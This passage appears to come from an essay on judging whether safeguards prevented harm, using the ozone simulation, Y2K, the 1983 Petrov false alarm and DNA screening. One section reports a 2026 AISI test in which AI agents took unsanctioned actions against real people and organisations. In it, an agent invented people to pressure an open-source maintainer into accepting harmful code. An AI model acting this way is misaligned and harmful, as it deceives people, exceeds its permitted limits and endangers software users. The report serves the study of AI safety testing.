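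The NESS test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Suppose that the software and the clerk each miss 10% of dangerous orders, independently. Of 100 such orders, all 100 would get through with no safeguard, 10 with one and 1 with both. Dropping either safeguard alone would let through 9 more orders, and then dropping the other would let through another 90. Adding up the effects of dropping each one alone gives 18 orders, although together the safeguards stop 99. A government deciding which safeguards to keep should therefore compare combinations of them.

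### The ozone layer without regulation

Researchers can rarely compare history with what would have happened without a safeguard, but atmospheric scientists have simulated one such alternative in detail. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Countries agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a model linking the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds to simulate a world in which nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year.

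In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The large polar losses, which in reality are seasonal, lasted all year. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058, so monitoring only that region would have shown no decline for decades.

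The simulation is good evidence about what the chemicals would have done because it sets their production directly and follows well-tested chemistry. But CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and *It’s official*, a review of the study, points out that the model left out their effect on sea temperatures.

The simulation removes all regulation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and other countries might have passed their own laws without a treaty. The growth rate also matters, because over 85 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies production by about 12, while growth of 1% multiplies it by only 2.3. We can't work out from the chemistry which path companies and voters would have chosen. Even Richard Stolarski, a scientist who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty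 to work so well.

For most AI safeguards, the uncertain part is much larger. No model of how companies, armies and voters behave is nearly as reliable as models of ozone chemistry, so a simulation of a world without audits would mostly reflect the assumptions about people built into it.

### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years repairing them, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

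*Y2K Aftermath* (U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on the Y2K problem and concludes that the effort was justified. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent worldwide, perhaps $500 billion, was wasted. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have repaired systems only when they failed, with exceptions for a few critical ones.

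The best evidence that the Y2K danger was real comes from tests in which people set the date forward themselves. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recounts that in 1997 the carmaker Chrysler closed one of its factories and turned the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and wouldn't let anyone in or out, and the system that recorded workers' hours failed. This test was an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it showed that unrepaired systems could fail, but not how long they would have stayed broken if engineers had started work only after the failure.

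Thomas also describes two aluminium plants that ran the same software. On the last day of 1996, the software at one plant couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year and shut down the whole system, which damaged equipment. Staff at the other plant, in Tasmania, heard about it in time and switched to manual control. Because the plants shared the fault, the comparison is good evidence that the warning prevented the damage. The case gives some support to both sides, since the fault was expensive where nobody expected it, but the Tasmanian staff avoided the damage without having rewritten the program in advance.

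Quiggin's main evidence is from places that prepared little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. Many small businesses also waited for systems to fail and coped. The Senate committee had been surprised by how little went wrong abroad and offered several explanations:

- outsiders knew little about how much other countries depended on computers or how well they had prepared;
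- countries did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised;
- multinational companies fixed systems in the countries where they operated;
- staff on standby and plans for manual operation worked better than expected.

Some people also argued that less prepared countries had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin calls this absurd in Italy's case, and says countries with older computers should have had more trouble. He also asks why Australia couldn't have copied repairs that others had developed, if that was how Italy succeeded.

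That is a strong argument about what one country should have spent, but a weaker one about the whole world, because Italian companies could use software that American firms had already corrected and learn from their mistakes. If every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy. The two sides are therefore partly applying the but-for test to different things. Removing all the repairs might have caused serious disruption, even if removing the last half of the spending would have changed very little.

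Missing data make the dispute harder to settle. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quickly fixed, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there. The witnesses also had a stake in the answer. The committee was partly judging its own work, Thomas had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international year-2000 repair business, and Quiggin had published sceptical columns since 1998. On balance, the evidence suggests that the faults were real and some repairs were essential, but rich countries checked far more systems than they needed to.

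### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. According to Physics Today, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the two countries were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so.

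Russia Matters gives the familiar account, in which Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war. This account assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles if his report had been different.

There are good reasons to doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. False alarms were fairly common, and Soviet forces had procedures for checking them. Sceptics argue that the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Chatham House takes a middle position, crediting Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, readying the forces to receive a launch order. Leaders would still have had to give that order.

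If the procedures would have stopped a war anyway, this is another case of overdetermination, and neither Petrov nor the procedures pass the but-for test. But nobody can be certain that the procedures would have worked. Suppose that a report of a real attack had a 2% chance of leading to war, which is an invented figure. Russia Matters quotes an estimate that about 100 million people would have died on the first day. Petrov's report would then have prevented two million deaths on average, even though war probably would not have happened without it.

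The two explanations suggest different reforms. If the outcome depended on Petrov's judgement, another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack, and armies should select and train people who are willing to doubt their instruments. If it depended on the procedures, countries should keep the requirement for independent confirmation, and replacing the officer would matter less. Separating these effects would require changing either the officer or the procedures while keeping the other the same, and a single night doesn't provide that comparison. An army that automated Petrov's job because it believed the procedures were sound would be testing that belief while real missiles were ready to launch.

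### A maintainer who refused harmful code

A recent case involving AI is better documented. In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a computer-security challenge in simulated networks. It had given the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account on 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, but the maintainer refused.

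The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project, at least at that point, but it's less clear that harm would have followed without the refusal. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within an hour of the alert. If the maintainer had approved the code, they might have contained it before many people installed it. AISI nevertheless describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it depended on people being alert instead of on a reliable technical barrier. The staff discovered the traffic through general monitoring, after the agent had acted.

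In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. This mistake may have made misbehaviour more likely, but it can't have been necessary for it, since agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The absence of the filters may have contributed too, but they were off in every run, so the results can't show how much they would have helped.

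Researchers can repeat AISI's test, unlike the night in 1983. They could give agents solvable or impossible tasks, with the filters on or off, on a sealed imitation of the internet. Dividing 122 runs among the four combinations would give about 30 for each. They could then see what effect each change had alone and whether the two together had a larger effect. However, an agent might behave differently if it recognised the imitation. AISI doesn't yet know when its agents understood that their actions were affecting real people.

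### Records that survivors leave

Even a long record of safety can mislead, because only survivors can examine it. Critch and Krueger estimate that the natural risk of human extinction in the next century is at most about 1%. They note that nature hasn't made humanity extinct in the past 100 centuries, and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that hasn't happened in n trials as 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 1 in 102 here. But anyone able to do this calculation would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk had been.

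If a million planets each had a 1% risk of extinction per century and another million each had a 10% risk, about 366,000 of the safer planets would still have inhabitants after 100 centuries, compared with about 27 of the more dangerous ones. All the survivors would see 100 centuries without extinction, so those on the 27 dangerous planets would badly underestimate their risk.

The example also shows why a clean record is some evidence of safety, since nearly all the survivors live on safer planets. If dangerous planets had been far more common, more of the survivors would be wrong to think their planet was safe. Philosophers disagree about whether we should reason as though we were a random survivor. Craters on the Moon avoid this problem because they record how often large objects strike and would be there whether or not anyone had survived on Earth, but no similar record exists for AI.

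This kind of selection matters much less for disasters that leave many survivors. Historians can count pandemics and wars that killed millions because people survived to describe them. The fact that no AI-assisted pandemic has happened yet is therefore ordinary evidence, although it covers only the few years in which capable design models have existed.

Another problem is that successful prevention looks like needless alarm. Suppose someone in 1999 thought the year-2000 bug was equally likely to be seriously dangerous or harmless. If the repairs were thorough, that person might put the chance of a quiet New Year at 95% if the danger was serious and 99% if it wasn't. A quiet New Year should then lower their belief in a serious danger only from 50% to 49%. Places that made no repairs would provide much stronger evidence, which is why so much of the argument is about Italy.

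People who recommend precautions can benefit from this ambiguity. Quiggin points out that a manager who paid for repairs could credit them if nothing went wrong, while one who refused risked blame and a lawsuit if anything failed. That encouraged overspending before a fixed, well-publicised date. Engineered pandemics have no such date, and after twenty years without one, a finance minister may decide that a safeguard against them was never needed.

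Quiggin recommends evaluating preventive programmes afterwards and appointing somebody to argue against them beforehand. Such evaluations are rare. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, a later essay, that almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined the costs and benefits of the year-2000 repairs. An agency that pays for DNA screening could make its programme easier to evaluate by stating in advance what would count against it. For example, the agency could send suppliers harmless test orders that resemble dangerous ones, and count how many they would have filled with the screening software on and with it off. If the suppliers' clerks caught nearly all the test orders without the software, the agency would have a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.
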